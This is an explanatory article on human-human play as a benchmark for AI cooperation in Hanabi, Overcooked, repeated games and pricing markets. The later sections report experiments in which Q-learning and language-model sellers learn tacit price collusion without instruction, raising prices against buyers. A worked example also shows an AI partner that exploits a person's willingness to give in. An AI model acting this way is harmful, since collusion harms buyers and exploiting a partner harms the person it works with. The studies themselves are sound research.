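# Human Self-Play as a Benchmark for Human-AI Cooperation in Games

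## What is human self-play, and why judge AI cooperation by it?

In human self-play, every player in a game is a person. Researchers use the score that people reach together, called the human reference score, as a standard for judging how well an AI agent cooperates with a person. This research often uses the card game Hanabi, a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

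The term "self-play" comes from machine learning, where it means that copies of one agent play every position in a game. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent after each batch of games, and copies of the adjusted agent play the next batch. Self-play led to programs that beat the best human players at Go and poker, and it is also the usual way to train a team of cooperating agents.

Human self-play pairs different people, because a person cannot be copied and, in a game with hidden cards, one person playing both seats would see both hands. A lot depends on what the partners have in common before the first move. Two strangers resemble two AI agents in cross-play, where agents from separate training runs meet for the first time. Long-standing partners have adapted to each other over many games, so they are closer to AI self-play. Papers use the term for different pairings. *The Hanabi Challenge*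 (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) uses human "self-play" to mean play within an established team. *Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) applies the phrase to any two people, including participants who did not know whom they faced.

Many human pairs fall in between. On hanab.live, a website for playing Hanabi, a community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, which are shared ways of choosing and interpreting moves beyond what the rules dictate, so even two members who have never met have learned from the same guide. Scores from the site therefore reflect taught play rather than typical human play, as Fukushima and Puphal (2026) point out in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*.

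### Three pairings, one measure

With people (H) and agents (AI) there are three ways to fill two seats: H-H, H-AI and AI-AI. Researchers compare them by the expected score J(x,y), the average result over many games when x and y are partners. The two seats can differ, since one player moves first or stands nearer the stove, so Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, average over both arrangements:

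$$J(x,y)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(x_1,y_2)+R(y_1,x_2)\right]$$

Here R is the score of one game (the paper also writes J for this), and the subscript marks the seat. J(AI,AI) is an agent's self-play score. J(AI,AI′) is a cross-play score, where AI′ comes from a separate training run.

H stands for a population. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) treats people as an unknown probability distribution over ways of playing. J(H,AI) is then an average over people who each play with the same agent, and J(H,H) is an average over pairs of people. If the two members of each pair are drawn independently from the population, J(H,H) is the score of strangers. Pairs who chose each other and practised would score differently, probably higher.

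Hanabi and Overcooked are common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same score, so a single J describes how well a pair does. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Each player has her own payoff, J₁ or J₂, and a pair can do well on one and badly on the other.

### The rules of the three games

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player sees the others' hands but not her own. On her turn, she gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. A hint uses one of eight shared information tokens and identifies every card of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. If a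 played card comes next in its colour's stack, it joins the stack; otherwise, the team loses one of its three lives. The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when everyone has had one more turn after the last card is drawn.

Tokens are scarce. Bard and colleagues count at most 29 hints in a game, and the team wants to play 25 cards, each with a colour and a rank. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. If a partner points out one red card, a player will often infer that she can play it at once, since the partner had little other reason to mention it.

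A team scores one point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, although some shuffles make 25 impossible (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*). If the team loses its third life, strict scoring, which is the published rule, gives it 0. Partial scoring, which much of the early research on Hanabi used, lets it keep the points for cards already on the stacks. The two rules can give weak teams very different scores, so comparing human and AI scores isn't very informative unless both follow the same rule.

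*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a research version of the commercial video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving hatch. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and the aim is to serve as many as possible before time runs out. At each step, a cook moves in one of four directions, stands still, or interacts with what is in front of them. Both cooks see the whole kitchen. The hard part is dividing the work and staying out of each other's way, and the five original kitchens test these skills in different ways. In one, neither cook can serve a soup alone. Scores depend on the kitchen and the length of the game, so there is no single maximum score like Hanabi's 25.

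In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' version, each player earns 0.60 if both cooperate and 0.20 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1.00 and the cooperator nothing. Each player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. When the game is repeated, players can punish a defection in later rounds, so cooperation can be in both players' interest. Cooperation can still collapse near a known end, because nobody can punish a defection in the last round. The experimenters therefore ran each game for 50 to 57 rounds and did not tell participants the number.

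### Why a self-play score does not carry over to people

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play comes with a guarantee. Let J₁(x,y) be the payoff of x against opponent y. A minimax strategy m is one that makes the worst case as good as possible:

$$v=\max_x \min_y J_1(x,y), \qquad\text{so}\qquad J_1(m,y)\ge v \ \text{ for every } y$$

In two-player zero-sum games, sound self-play algorithms converge to a minimax strategy, which does not lose on average against any opponent if neither side has a built-in advantage. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes this guarantee and explains that it does not extend to games involving cooperation, where self-play may perform poorly with people even with infinite computing power.

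A small example from Carroll and colleagues shows why an agent trained by self-play can do well against a person but badly as that person's teammate. The agent moves left or right, and then the person replies. In the zero-sum version, the agent goes right, where it is guaranteed at least 3. The person picks the wrong reply, and the agent gets 7. In the common-payoff version, the agent goes left, where the best reply would give both players 8. The person again picks the wrong reply, and both get 1, the lowest payoff available. If self-play has found the best possible joint strategy, the agent's score with itself, J(AI,AI), is an upper bound on its score with any partner, but not a lower bound.

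A self-play agent can also do badly with a partner who makes no mistakes. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes two players who each pull one of ten identical levers and earn a point only if they pull the same one. A self-play agent settles on some lever and scores 1.0 with its copy every time. Agents from separate runs settle on different levers, and if each lever is equally likely, two such agents match one time in ten. If one lever instead pays 0.9, strangers should choose it because it is the only one that stands out; choosing at random among the other nine earns 1/9, or about 0.11. But maximising J(AI,AI) rules out this lever, the best choice with a stranger, because a pair of copies can earn 1.0 on any of the others.

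In Hanabi, the same team found that twelve agents trained with one self-play method averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. They then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, and had each play one game with a strong self-play agent and one with an agent trained with their own method, other-play. Other-play trains an agent with partners whose card colours are randomly relabelled, so that it cannot rely on arbitrary colour codes. People averaged 9.15 with the self-play agent and 15.75 with the other-play agent. The self-play agent scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random seed of their training run, so even a good cross-play score with closely related agents did not predict the result with people.

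Those human averages use partial scoring. Teams with the self-play agent lost all three lives in 85% of games, so under strict scoring they could have averaged at most 3.75. Teams with the other-play agent lost 45% of games, so their limit would be 13.75. The ranking of the agents is fairly safe, but it is hard to judge how good 15.75 is. Each participant played only with the two bots, so the study has no J(H,H) for the same people.

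Large language models have the problem too, although they learn mainly from text and not from self-play in a particular game. Hayler and colleagues tested them on a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. Alice can signal with a light for free, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" work equally well, so without a prior agreement Alice should remove the wall and the pair should take a sure 5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat and did well with a copy of itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as Bob, took the light to mean a dog. Mixed pairs of models scored well below 5, although the prompts told them to play for a high cross-play score. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5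 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

### A standard other than winning

For most of the history of game-playing AI, the human was the opponent and success meant winning. A common-payoff game has no opponent, so it needs a different benchmark. The theoretical maximum score is a poor one because people may have no realistic way to reach it, and J(AI,AI), the score when the AI plays with itself, can depend on private codes that no human partner knows. Wins by mixed teams are also ambiguous. AI-human teams did well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, but Carroll and colleagues suggest that the AI's individual skill may explain this better than any coordination with people. J(H,H), the score when two people play together, allows a cleaner comparison because only one of the partners changes. The difference J(H,AI) − J(H,H) then estimates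 the effect of replacing a human partner with an AI, provided that both scores come from the same kind of people playing under the same rules.

In an early experiment of this sort, from 2014, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had 58 people, nearly all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, play four repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. They used human performance as the benchmark. Each participant played with another person, an older learning algorithm, a newer one named S++, and a program in the style of tit-for-tat, without knowing which was which. Pairs of S++ earned more on average than pairs of people, who often failed to find a compromise that would have benefited both. With a human partner, though, S++ did about as well as another human did, so the AI-AI result alone would have suggested better performance with people than S++ achieved.

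By 2017, Eger and colleagues had paired people with a hand-written Hanabi agent, as Hu and colleagues report. In 2019, Bard and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a benchmark for AI research. They wanted a human comparison but decided the data would be too hard to collect, because players tire and online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases the records. They used hand-written programs for comparison instead. Carroll and colleagues introduced the Overcooked kitchens the same year, recorded pairs of people playing, and trained agents on a model of those people's moves.

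Human games have since served three purposes. One is as a baseline, which requires only the scores. Fukushima and Puphal report a mean score of 18.52 for human games on hanab.live and 24.16 for a strong AI agent in self-play. This compares J(H,H) with J(AI,AI), so it doesn't show how well the agent would play with one of those players.

Researchers can also test an agent with human partners or with a human proxy, an agent trained on recorded human games to stand in for people. Dizdarević and colleagues built proxies from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live, and a research team can test its agent in 1,000 games with them. In Overcooked, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) used both a proxy and 73 paid participants.

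Human self-play can also serve as a training target. An agent can learn the best response to a model of human play, meaning the policy that scores highest with that fixed partner. It can instead learn under human regularisation, which rewards high scores but penalises moves that are unlikely under the human model. The Diplomacy agent from 2022 combined this penalty with self-play, and its makers tested it in a 200-game tournament with people.

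The same human move can be useful in one of these roles and harmful in another. Suppose that players often discard a card they should have kept. This lowers the baseline set by their games. Test partners should still make the mistake, because real partners will, but an agent that uses human play as a target will learn the mistake too. The roles also need separate data, because an agent trained on the games behind its test partners has in effect trained on the test. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore keep their proxies and most of their data private, and release only 3,079 games for training.

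## What is the best possible outcome, and how close do human pairs come?

In a common-payoff game, the best outcome is the highest score the pair can reach. In a mixed-motive game, the two players may prefer different outcomes, so choosing the best one requires a rule for combining their payoffs. An AI partner can look much better than a human partner under one rule and worse under another.

### Rules for combining two payoffs

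The simplest rule adds up the two players' average payoffs:

$$W=J_1+J_2$$

Total payoff counts a point the same whoever gets it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used, mutual cooperation has the highest total, 1.20, compared with 1.00 for one-sided defection and 0.40 for mutual defection. But if the lone defector earned 1.30 instead of 1.00, one-sided defection would have the highest total, even though one player exploits the other.

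Another rule considers only the player who gets less:

$$M=\min(J_1,J_2)$$

Under this rule, no gain to the better-off player can make up for a loss to the other. A compromise between the two is the Nash bargaining product, which comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on how two parties might divide the gains from a deal:

$$N=(J_1-d_1)(J_2-d_2)$$

Here d₁ and d₂ are what the players get if they fail to agree, and the rule applies only to outcomes that give each player at least that much. If two outcomes have the same total gain, the product is larger for the more even one. Unlike the other two rules, the product also ranks outcomes in the same order whatever units each player's payoffs are in. If one player's payoffs are in cents and the other's in dollars, total payoff counts a cent as much as a dollar.

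An outcome (J₁, J₂) is Pareto-efficient if no other feasible outcome gives one player more without giving the other less. This criterion doesn't determine how payoffs are divided between the players. In a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, every outcome except mutual defection is Pareto-efficient, including the two in which one player earns 1.00 and the other earns nothing.

When both players always receive the same score, the same outcome is best by all of these standards. This is a large part of why Hanabi and Overcooked are appealing benchmarks.

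The usual reference point at the other end is the Nash (or non-cooperative) equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is mutual defection, which gives each player 0.20. Studies of repeated games normally use the single-round equilibrium because repetition adds infinitely many others, which can include mutual cooperation.

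With a floor F and an optimum O, a normalised score gives the share of the possible improvement that a pair achieved:

$$S=\frac{J-F}{O-F}$$

A pair that averages 0.40 each in the Prisoner's Dilemma has a normalised score of (0.40 − 0.20)/(0.60 − 0.20), or 0.5. But the equilibrium is only a loose floor, because two players who choose at random earn 0.45 on average, a normalised score of 0.63 with no skill. Some games also have several equilibria, so the floor depends on which one the researcher picks.

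Researchers can put the human reference score in the denominator instead of the optimum:

$$S_H=\frac{J(H,AI)-F}{J(H,H)-F}=\frac{S(H,AI)}{S(H,H)}$$

A score of 1 now means "as good as a human partner" instead of "as good as possible", and the scale has no fixed upper limit. S_H is a ratio of two normalised scores, so it rises when the AI does better or when human pairs do worse. If the AI reaches 0.6 of the possible improvement, S_H is 3 when human pairs reach 0.2 and 0.75 when they reach 0.8. When human pairs play close to the floor, small differences in their score change the ratio greatly. Unlike S, S_H helps in deciding whether to replace a human partner. It makes sense to report S(H,AI) and S(H,H) separately, because readers can then calculate the ratio themselves.

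### An example in which the pair gains and the person loses

Suppose two players each choose option A or option B. If both choose A, player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets 2. If both choose B, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 5. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Both players want to coordinate, but they prefer different options.

In one equilibrium, each player picks their own favourite with probability 5/7. They then match in 20 of 49 rounds on average and earn 10/7, or about 1.43, each. If both tossed a fair coin instead, they would each earn 1.75, so here too the equilibrium is worse than chance. The best fair arrangement is to take turns, which gives each player an average of 3.5 per round.

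Suppose that human pairs coordinate 60% of the time, on each person's favourite equally often, so each person averages 0.6 × 3.5 = 2.1. An AI agent instead chooses its own favourite in every round, and its human partners give in 90% of the time. The AI averages 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the person averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

| Outcome | J₁ | J₂ | Total | Worse-off player | Nash product (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
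| Mixed equilibrium | 1.43 | 1.43 | 2.86 | 1.43 | 2.04 |
| Two people | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 4.41 |
| AI (J₁) and person (J₂) | 4.5 | 1.8 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 8.1 |
| Taking turns | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 3.5 | 12.25 |

The human-AI pair scores much higher than two people on total payoff and on the Nash product, even if the latter uses the mixed equilibrium instead of zero as the no-agreement point. The normalised score for total payoff is 0.83 for the human-AI pair and 0.32 for two people, so S_H is about 2.6. For the person's own payoff, with 3.5 as the optimum, the scores are 0.18 with the AI and 0.32 with another person, so S_H is about 0.55. The claim "AI achieves 2.6 times the human gain from coordination" would be correct, even though the person would have been better off with a human partner.

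Pareto efficiency doesn't rank the two pairings either, because neither is better for both players and both are inefficient. If the person gave in every time, the human-AI pair would reach an efficient outcome, with 5 for the AI and 2 for the person, but the person would still be below 2.1.

The 90% coordination rate doesn't show that people find the AI easy to work with. Against a partner that never moves, giving in earns 2 and holding out earns nothing, so a sensible person gives in whether she likes the arrangement or not. If the AI plays for another person who receives its 4.5, the comparison is between two people's interests. If nobody receives the 4.5, only the human's payoff matters, and the AI is the worse partner.

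Laboratory results can follow part of this pattern. *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (2018) reports an experiment in which a person and an algorithm each ran a firm and decided how much to produce, and the price fell as output rose. Between rounds 400 and 600, the algorithm's median profit was 70.30 and its human rival's was 64.80. In an earlier experiment with two people, the median profit under collusion was 68.53. These figures suggest that the algorithm did better than a human would have in its place, and that its rival did worse than with another human. Unlike in the invented example, the two medians add up to slightly less than for two people. The evidence is only suggestive, because the figures for two people come from a different experiment and the human rival's shortfall is only about 5%.

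### People and S++ in four repeated games

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' 2014 experiment shows more directly how far human pairs fall short of the best possible outcome, because the cooperative payoffs in most of its games are easy to calculate. Participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games.

In Chicken, each player earns 0.84 if both yield. If only one yields, that player earns 0.33 and the other earns 1.00. If neither yields, both earn nothing. Shapley's game resembles rock, paper, scissors. Neither player earns anything in three of the nine combinations of moves, and in the remaining six one player earns 1 and the other earns 0. Random play gives each player 1/3 on average, while taking turns to win gives each 0.5. The researchers designed the fourth game, Chaos, so that the right move would not be obvious.

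Participants saw the full payoff table and learned after each round what their partner had chosen. They earned between $5 and $15, in proportion to their payoffs. Their partners included S++, a program that computes a set of candidate strategies from the payoff table. Some of these strategies lead the partner towards an outcome, and others follow the partner. S++ plays a strategy for a few rounds, compares the resulting payoff with its current target, and adjusts both the strategy and the target.

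| Game | One-round equilibrium, per player | Compromise, per player | Pairs over 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.20 | 0.60 | S++ clearly ahead of people |
| Chicken | 0.33, 0.67 or 1.00 | 0.84 | S++ not ahead |
| Shapley's game | 0.33 | 0.50 | S++ ahead by less |
| Chaos | 0.46 and 0.67 | Not obvious, by design | S++ clearly ahead |

The average payoffs of S++ pairs rose over time in every game, as the two copies found a compromise and kept to it. In Chicken, though, each copy began by trying to bully the other, and the two sometimes took more than 50 rounds to settle on yielding. The payoffs of human pairs did not consistently rise, and even after 50 rounds many pairs had not discovered that both players do better by cooperating.

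S++ is unusually quick for a learning algorithm. When eight algorithms each played the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of themselves, only S++ reached mutual cooperation within 100 rounds. Two settled on mutual defection, and the other five were still earning about what random players earn. So people fell behind the best program of its kind in 2014, but they did better overall than the older learning algorithm in the same experiment.

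Human play is fairly clearly not a ceiling in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who cooperate throughout earn 0.60 each, and human pairs earned much less. An AI partner that only matched J(H,H) would pass the test while falling well short of an outcome that both players would prefer. Hanabi is similar, since strong agents average far higher scores with their own copies than people do with each other.

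The human average is also a poor estimate of the best possible outcome because, as the experimenters warned, human results in repeated games are highly sensitive to the framing of the game, the time allowed and random noise. Friends who could talk might well have reached 0.60 easily. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) attributes a similar human shortfall to people breaking promises or abandoning cooperation that was already working, which seem more like habits than limits on what people can achieve.

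An AI partner may not easily lift people above the human average. When paired with people, S++ did only about as well as people did with each other, and a person who stops cooperating can hold the score down whoever their partner is.

### When the players' cooperation harms buyers

All of these calculations count only the players. This is harmless in a card game, but in a market the sellers may be the only players, and the calculations then leave out the buyers. The standard laboratory version is the Bertrand game, in which sellers name prices and buyers go to the cheapest. If all sellers keep the price high, they share a large profit, but each can take the whole market by charging slightly less. For the sellers this is much like a Prisoner's Dilemma in which keeping prices high is the cooperative move. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers do this without an agreement, and they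 call a price above the one-round equilibrium supracompetitive.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simulated sellers learned on their own to collude without communicating. The sellers used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price in each situation and updates it by trial and error. When one seller cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time and then gradually returned to cooperation. People also collude tacitly, so the simulations left open whether algorithms make collusion worse.

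Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, put people and Q-learning sellers into the same market. Sixty computerised buyers each want one unit and will pay up to 4 for it. The sellers have no costs and choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Werner takes a price of 1 as the competitive benchmark, and 4 is the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit. At any price p up to 4, the gains divide as follows:

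$$\underbrace{60p}_{\text{sellers' profit}}+\underbrace{60(4-p)}_{\text{buyers' saving}}=240$$

The total payoff to buyers and sellers does not depend on the price. If the social optimum is the highest such total, the competitive price and the monopoly price are equally good, and choosing between them requires a view about distribution. The result of the rule that protects the worse-off party depends on who counts as a party. It gives a price of 2 if the buyers are one group and the sellers another, and a price close to 0 if the 60 buyers and two sellers are treated as individuals. The choice is easier in markets where some buyers drop out as prices rise, because high prices also reduce the total gain.

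Werner first trained the algorithms against each other in simulation and then fixed their strategies. He recruited 313 participants for the markets with at least one person. Each played three matches against changing rivals, and each match had a 5% chance of ending after every round. Participants knew which sellers were algorithms. An inactive participant received each algorithm's profit, so undercutting an algorithm could still reduce a person's earnings. The human figures below are averages over all three matches, and the last column is the normalised score (p − 1)/(4 − 1).

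| Sellers | Mean market price | Normalised price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 people | 2.48 | 0.49 |
| 1 person, 1 algorithm | 2.61 | 0.54 |
| 2 algorithms | 3.97 | 0.99 |
| 3 people | 1.86 | 0.29 |
| 2 people, 1 algorithm | 1.32 | 0.11 |
| 1 person, 2 algorithms | 2.48 | 0.49 |
| 3 algorithms | 2.26 | 0.42 |

On this scale, a score of 1 is the best possible outcome for the sellers and the worst for the buyers. Two algorithms come almost as close to the sellers' optimum as the rules allow, leaving the buyers about 2 of the 240 units of gain, compared with about 91 when the sellers are two people. If the human reference score were a target for cooperation, the algorithms would have passed it easily, but they would have left the buyers worse off.

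The human baseline is still useful for measuring the harm algorithms cause. All of these markets except the one with two people and one algorithm would look strongly collusive compared with the competitive price of 1, but algorithms do more harm than human sellers mainly in markets with two algorithms and no people. Three algorithms also charged more than three people at first, but the gap disappeared as the people gained experience. The people's average price rose from 1.57 in the first match to 2.40 in the third, compared with 2.26 for the algorithms. Human prices also rose in two-seller markets, from 2.14 to 2.84, but stayed far below the algorithms' 3.97.

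Average prices in the mixed market with one person and one algorithm did not differ significantly from those in the human market. Werner had only ten independent groups for the two-person market, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference. The average also combines very different kinds of play. The algorithm he chose for these markets follows a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. It charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 or both charged 1 in the last round, and 1 otherwise. A person can cooperate with it at 4 and earn 120 every round. Or she can wait until both have charged 1, undercut the algorithm at 3 when it goes back to 4, and sell to all 60 buyers for 180. The algorithm then charges 1 in the next round, when she can match it and earn 30. She averages 105 over this cycle, so exploiting the algorithm in a two-seller market earns less than cooperating with it.

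Werner estimates that 61% of participants in the last match always cooperated with the algorithm, 29% exploited it and 10% stayed at 1. The payoffs change with two algorithms and one person. Cooperation earns 80 a round, while the same cycle of exploitation earns 180 and then 20, or 100 on average. Fewer participants cooperated (48%), but the share of exploiters did not grow. Instead, 22% stayed at 1, the worst of the three strategies.

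When two people faced one algorithm, prices fell to 1.32, below those set by three people, though the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). The two people had to coordinate with each other to either cooperate with the algorithm or exploit it, and most failed. The lower prices were a failure of cooperation for the sellers but benefited the buyers.

*Human-Algorithm Interaction* (Normann and Sternberg, 2021) reports the opposite effect in a three-seller experiment. The 309 participants could charge only 100 or 60, and 24 buyers would pay up to 100. In some markets, an algorithm made one seller's decisions, with the profit again going to an inactive participant. The algorithm began with the high price, then charged it with a probability equal to the share of its rivals who had charged it in the previous round. When participants didn't know whether an algorithm was present, sellers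 chose the high price 33.7% of the time with the algorithm and 18.7% without it. When participants did know, the rates were 28.2% and 26.2%, not a significant difference.

The two experiments differ in the algorithm's strategy and in the number of prices available, so adding one algorithm to a market has no single effect. Werner attributes the difference in results to how people responded to his algorithm. A rule that returns to the high price in proportion to what its rivals do may be easier for two people to follow than one that drops to the lowest useful price unless everyone agrees.

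Normann and Sternberg also used the normalised score to compare individual sellers' profits, with the low-price equilibrium (480 per round) as 0 and full collusion (800) as 1. Sellers as a group earned more when an algorithm was present, but the firm with the algorithm earned significantly less than its rivals. A single seller can score above 1 or below 0. A seller who undercuts two high-priced rivals earns 1,440, a score of 3, and one who charges 100 while another charges 60 earns nothing, a score of −1.5. A forgiving algorithm more often gets the low score, so each firm has a reason to let a competitor install one first.

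People with access to a collusive algorithm may not use it to collude. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) compared a market in which participants set prices themselves with one in which they could hand over pricing to a self-learning algorithm at the start of each match, and another in which they received its recommendations and could override them. Prices were lower in both algorithm markets than when people set them alone. So the 3.97 that Werner's algorithms reached together is evidence about markets without people in the loop, not a forecast for firms whose managers can intervene. Werner cites some field evidence of the same pattern from Assad and colleagues, who found that margins in two-station German petrol markets rose only once both stations had adopted pricing algorithms.

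Some experiments are hard to classify as human or AI play. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) describes one in which each participant designs a pricing rule, which then competes with another participant's rule for 50 periods. Whether the result counts as human self-play depends on whether the aim is to measure how people react during play or the strategies they intend.

### Language-model sellers

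Q-learning is too slow to train in a real market, and a rival can often exploit the trained algorithm, but large language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two sellers a language model with plain-language instructions to maximise long-run profit. Over 300 periods, the models had access to all past prices and their own sales and profits. They were not told how demand responded to price or that their competitor was a computer, and nothing in the instructions suggested collusion. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

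The wording of the prompt made a large difference. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-run profit, while the other mentioned that a lower price could sell more units. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first brought profits close to what a single owner of both firms would earn, and its models wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, the researchers rewound some runs and replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another run. The prices that followed were substantially higher. A revised version of the work finds that the main result, first seen in models from 2024, also holds for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting.

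In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) show that prices depend heavily on how a seller connects the model to the market. They measured prices on an index that runs from 0 at cost to 1 at the price ceiling. In their main market, as in Werner's, sellers offer identical goods and the one with the lowest price gets all the demand. For comparison, they tested seven standard learning algorithms in every possible pairing. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings that didn't include the UCB algorithm had ended in the competitive region, while the index for two copies of UCB stayed at 0.93.

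Language models that set a price every period after reading the raw history of both sellers' prices could keep prices well above cost when they played against copies of themselves. Models that read a summary and set probabilities over prices every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price. When the researchers paired different set-ups, one model could keep its price high while the other learned to price just below it, and both prices stayed above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that a competition authority cannot judge a pricing agent from its prompt and underlying model alone. For the same reason, a single AI-AI score is weak evidence of how language models in general behave as sellers.

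Differences between agents can also protect buyers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues from a pricing model that collusion is harder to sustain when the agents differ in patience, because an agent that cares less about future profit gains more by undercutting now. Real markets mix firms, models and instructions, so the high prices that identical copies sustain are probably closer to the worst case than the typical one. The poor coordination with strangers that is a problem in Hanabi may therefore keep prices down in a market.

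These experiments place language models' prices between the competitive price and the monopoly price, but they include no human sellers in the same market. They can therefore show that language models collude, but not that they collude more than people would, the comparison Werner thought necessary for Q-learning. Lee's *Bertrand_AI* dataset (2026) could support such a comparison. It records the prices, messages and stated reasons of 240 groups of three language-model sellers, across six levels of communication, under the protocol of an earlier experiment with people. Some groups mix models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while others use three separate sessions of one Google model, so a researcher could compare human groups with both kinds.

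*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) makes this kind of comparison in trading games where traders keep their own gains. The same games were played by 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents. The statistical agents captured the most surplus, with aggressive offers that their partners often rejected. Groups of people and groups of language models captured about the same total, so a normalised score based on total payoff would rate them as equals even though they traded in different ways.

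## How is a human reference score built, and how much does it depend on who plays?

A human reference score is an average over a set of games. To calculate it, researchers have to choose who plays, who plays with whom, what the players earn and know, and how to count lost and abandoned games. In two-player Hanabi, published averages for pairs of people range from 14.54 to 23.37 out of 25, a difference large enough to change whether an AI partner looks better or worse than a human one.

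The figures come from three teams. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which people played with human strangers and with AI agents. The team, which has the same lead author as the other-play study, also collected about 240,000 games from BoardGameArena, a general board game website. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) analyses games from hanab.live. Dizdarević and colleagues used earlier games from the same site for their Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2).

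| Source of the games | Who played | Lost games | Games | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoardGameArena | Anyone on the site | Count as 0 | About 235,000 | 15.88 |
| 2022 experiment | Recruited testers with unfamiliar experts | Count as 0 | 56 | 14.54 |
| 2022 experiment | Only the testers who called themselves experts | Count as 0 | 14 | 23.14 |
| hanab.live, February 2026 | Site users, after a screen for bots | Count as 0 | 425 | 18.5 |
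| hanab.live, February 2026 | The same games | Keep their points | 425 | 20.3 |
| hanab.live, AH2AC2 release | Site users who follow shared conventions | Absent | 1,858 | 23.37 |

### Choosing the players

The BoardGameArena average includes every game from a certain period. If scores there vary about as much as they do on hanab.live, an average over 235,000 games has a standard error of about 0.02, which is too small for chance to explain why the average is lower than most of the others. But it is a precise estimate only for people who use that site, and Hu and colleagues note that expert players tend to play elsewhere.

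Many Hanabi players use hanab.live, where a community called the H-Group has taught and added to a set of conventions since 2016. Its members agree on these conventions at the start of a game. The website also records what the hints have revealed about each card, so players don't have to remember. A player who blogs as vEnhance recalls that even with this record, perfect scores were rare before learning the H-Group conventions. One player's recollection is weak evidence, but it suggests that the conventions matter more than the website's memory aids.

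The right reference population depends on whom the AI will play with. A reference score from hanab.live is too high for an agent that will play with casual players, and one from BoardGameArena is too low for an agent that will play with enthusiasts.

When an experiment recruits volunteers, the reference score still depends on who plays. Hu and colleagues invited testers through a board game forum on Reddit, the BoardGameArena forum, Twitter, Facebook advertisements and two chat channels where Hanabi enthusiasts discuss conventions. Of the 56 testers, 2 called themselves newcomers, 17 beginners, 23 intermediate players and 14 experts. These self-described experts made up a quarter of the sample, probably a much larger share than among everyone who has played the game. More Facebook advertisements and fewer chat channels would presumably have produced a weaker group.

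The labels are also rough because testers chose their own. The expert partners the researchers recruited had all played for more than 500 hours, but a tester labeled "expert" may have had much less experience.

### Pairing them

When a human reference score comes from a website's game records, the players chose their own partners. Hu and colleagues say that many advanced players mostly play with people they know, so that they can discuss a game afterwards and improve their strategies. An average over such games includes both practised pairs and strangers, in unknown proportions. If an AI agent plays with each person for the first time, the comparison favours the human pairs, because some of them have already adapted to each other.

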